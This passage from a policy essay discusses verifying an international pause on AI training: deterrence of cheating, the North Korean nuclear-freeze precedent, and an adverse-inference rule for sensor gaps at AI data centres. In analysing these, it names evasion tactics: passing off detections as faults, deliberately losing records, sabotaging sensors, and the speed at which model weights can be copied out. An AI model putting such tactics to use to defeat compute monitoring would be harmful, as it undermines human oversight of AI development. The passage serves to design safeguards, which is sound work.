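The relevant $p$ is also lower than the chance of an alarm, because it is the chance that the reviewer detects the cheating, attributes it to the operator and persuades governments to act. If the operator can pass off half the detections as faults, $p$ falls by half. Enforcement is also weak under the draft treaty, because its executive council acts by consensus and presumably could not penalise the United States or China without that country's agreement.

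Deterrence may also fail because the gain from cheating is too large. A government that expects a few months' lead in AI to decide a conflict might accept any penalty its rivals could credibly threaten. It might also act openly, as North Korea did when it cut the seals in front of inspectors. The rule above applies only while the operator wants to stay hidden.

### Agreeing in advance what a missing record means

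An operator that fears detection can deliberately lose a record instead of faking it. Honest operators also have drives and cameras fail, so each loss will have a plausible excuse. Unless the agreement has a rule for missing records, the parties will have to negotiate each case.

The freeze in North Korea had this problem. The United States and the IAEA believed the country's duty to cooperate included preserving evidence of its past activities. North Korea replied that such questions belonged to a later stage. GAO found that neither the agreement nor its implementing documents defined cooperation on preserving information. North Korea could therefore refuse instruments on the waste tanks for years and still say it was complying.

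Financial auditing standards already specify how auditors should respond when a company withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues would apply the same principle to AI. If a company refused access without good reason, auditors would assume the missing evidence was unfavourable (an "adverse inference"). The company could take disputes to arbitration.

An agreement could treat any gap in sensor coverage during a hold as time when the unmonitored chips were training. If every sensor on the site failed for six hours, the reviewer would assume that the whole cluster had trained for a quarter of a day. If the sensors on one rack failed for ten days, the reviewer would assume 640 chip-days of training, or less than 0.01 days of the full cluster's work. The agreement could allow a total of, say, half a day of full-cluster training. If the assumed total exceeded that limit, the hold would continue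 until the reviewer had repeated the affected checks, and the next training interval would be shorter by the amount of progress the operator might have made.

This rule would not require the reviewer to accuse anyone, and it would give the operator a reason to keep its equipment working. But a rival state that wanted a longer delay could abuse the rule by damaging its own sensors. Both sides should therefore keep duplicate records of when each sensor was working, and inspectors should repair equipment only with the operator's staff present. Gaps at the gate need a separate rule, because a copy of the weights can leave in less than a minute. After such a gap, the reviewer should search harder for chips that could run the copy.
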